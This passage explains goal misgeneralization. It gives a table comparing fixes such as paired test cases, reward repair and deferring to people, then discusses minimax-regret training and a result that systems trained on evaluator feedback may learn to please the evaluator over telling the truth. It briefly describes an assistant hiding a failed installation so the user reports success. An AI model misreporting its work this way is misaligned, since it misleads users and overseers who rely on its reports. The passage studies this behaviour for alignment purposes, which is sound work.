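| Paired cases | Little, once someone has decided the right answers | Someone must suspect the proxy | Someone must create them |
| Repairing a reward | Repeated comparisons | Not needed, but there must be a reward to repair | Training produces them, usually in a simulator |
| Deferring | Someone must be available to take over | The system needs rules to test against the corrections | Not needed |

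In a household, asking a question is probably the easiest option, because the robot can ask about moving a laptop without actually moving it. A company with millions of chat logs can't ask every user, but it can generate thousands of paired answers. The methods also work well together. The reason a person gives for a correction can suggest which proxy to check with a paired test, and a case where two learned rules disagree can be the next question to ask.

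Developers with a simulator can search for unusual cases automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a system to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Following a proxy leads to a large shortfall where the proxy and the true goal conflict, so this training should concentrate on those cases, even if developers don't know the proxy in advance. But the method needs a reliable reward function in those cases, and the paper acknowledges that real ones may be wrong there.

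Human judges can be wrong there too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. "Say what the evaluator would approve" is then a proxy for "say what is true", and the two differ only when the evaluator makes a mistake. If an assistant hides a failed installation, a user who can't see the error will say it succeeded, which supports the proxy. The developer has to ask somebody who can check whether the program is there.
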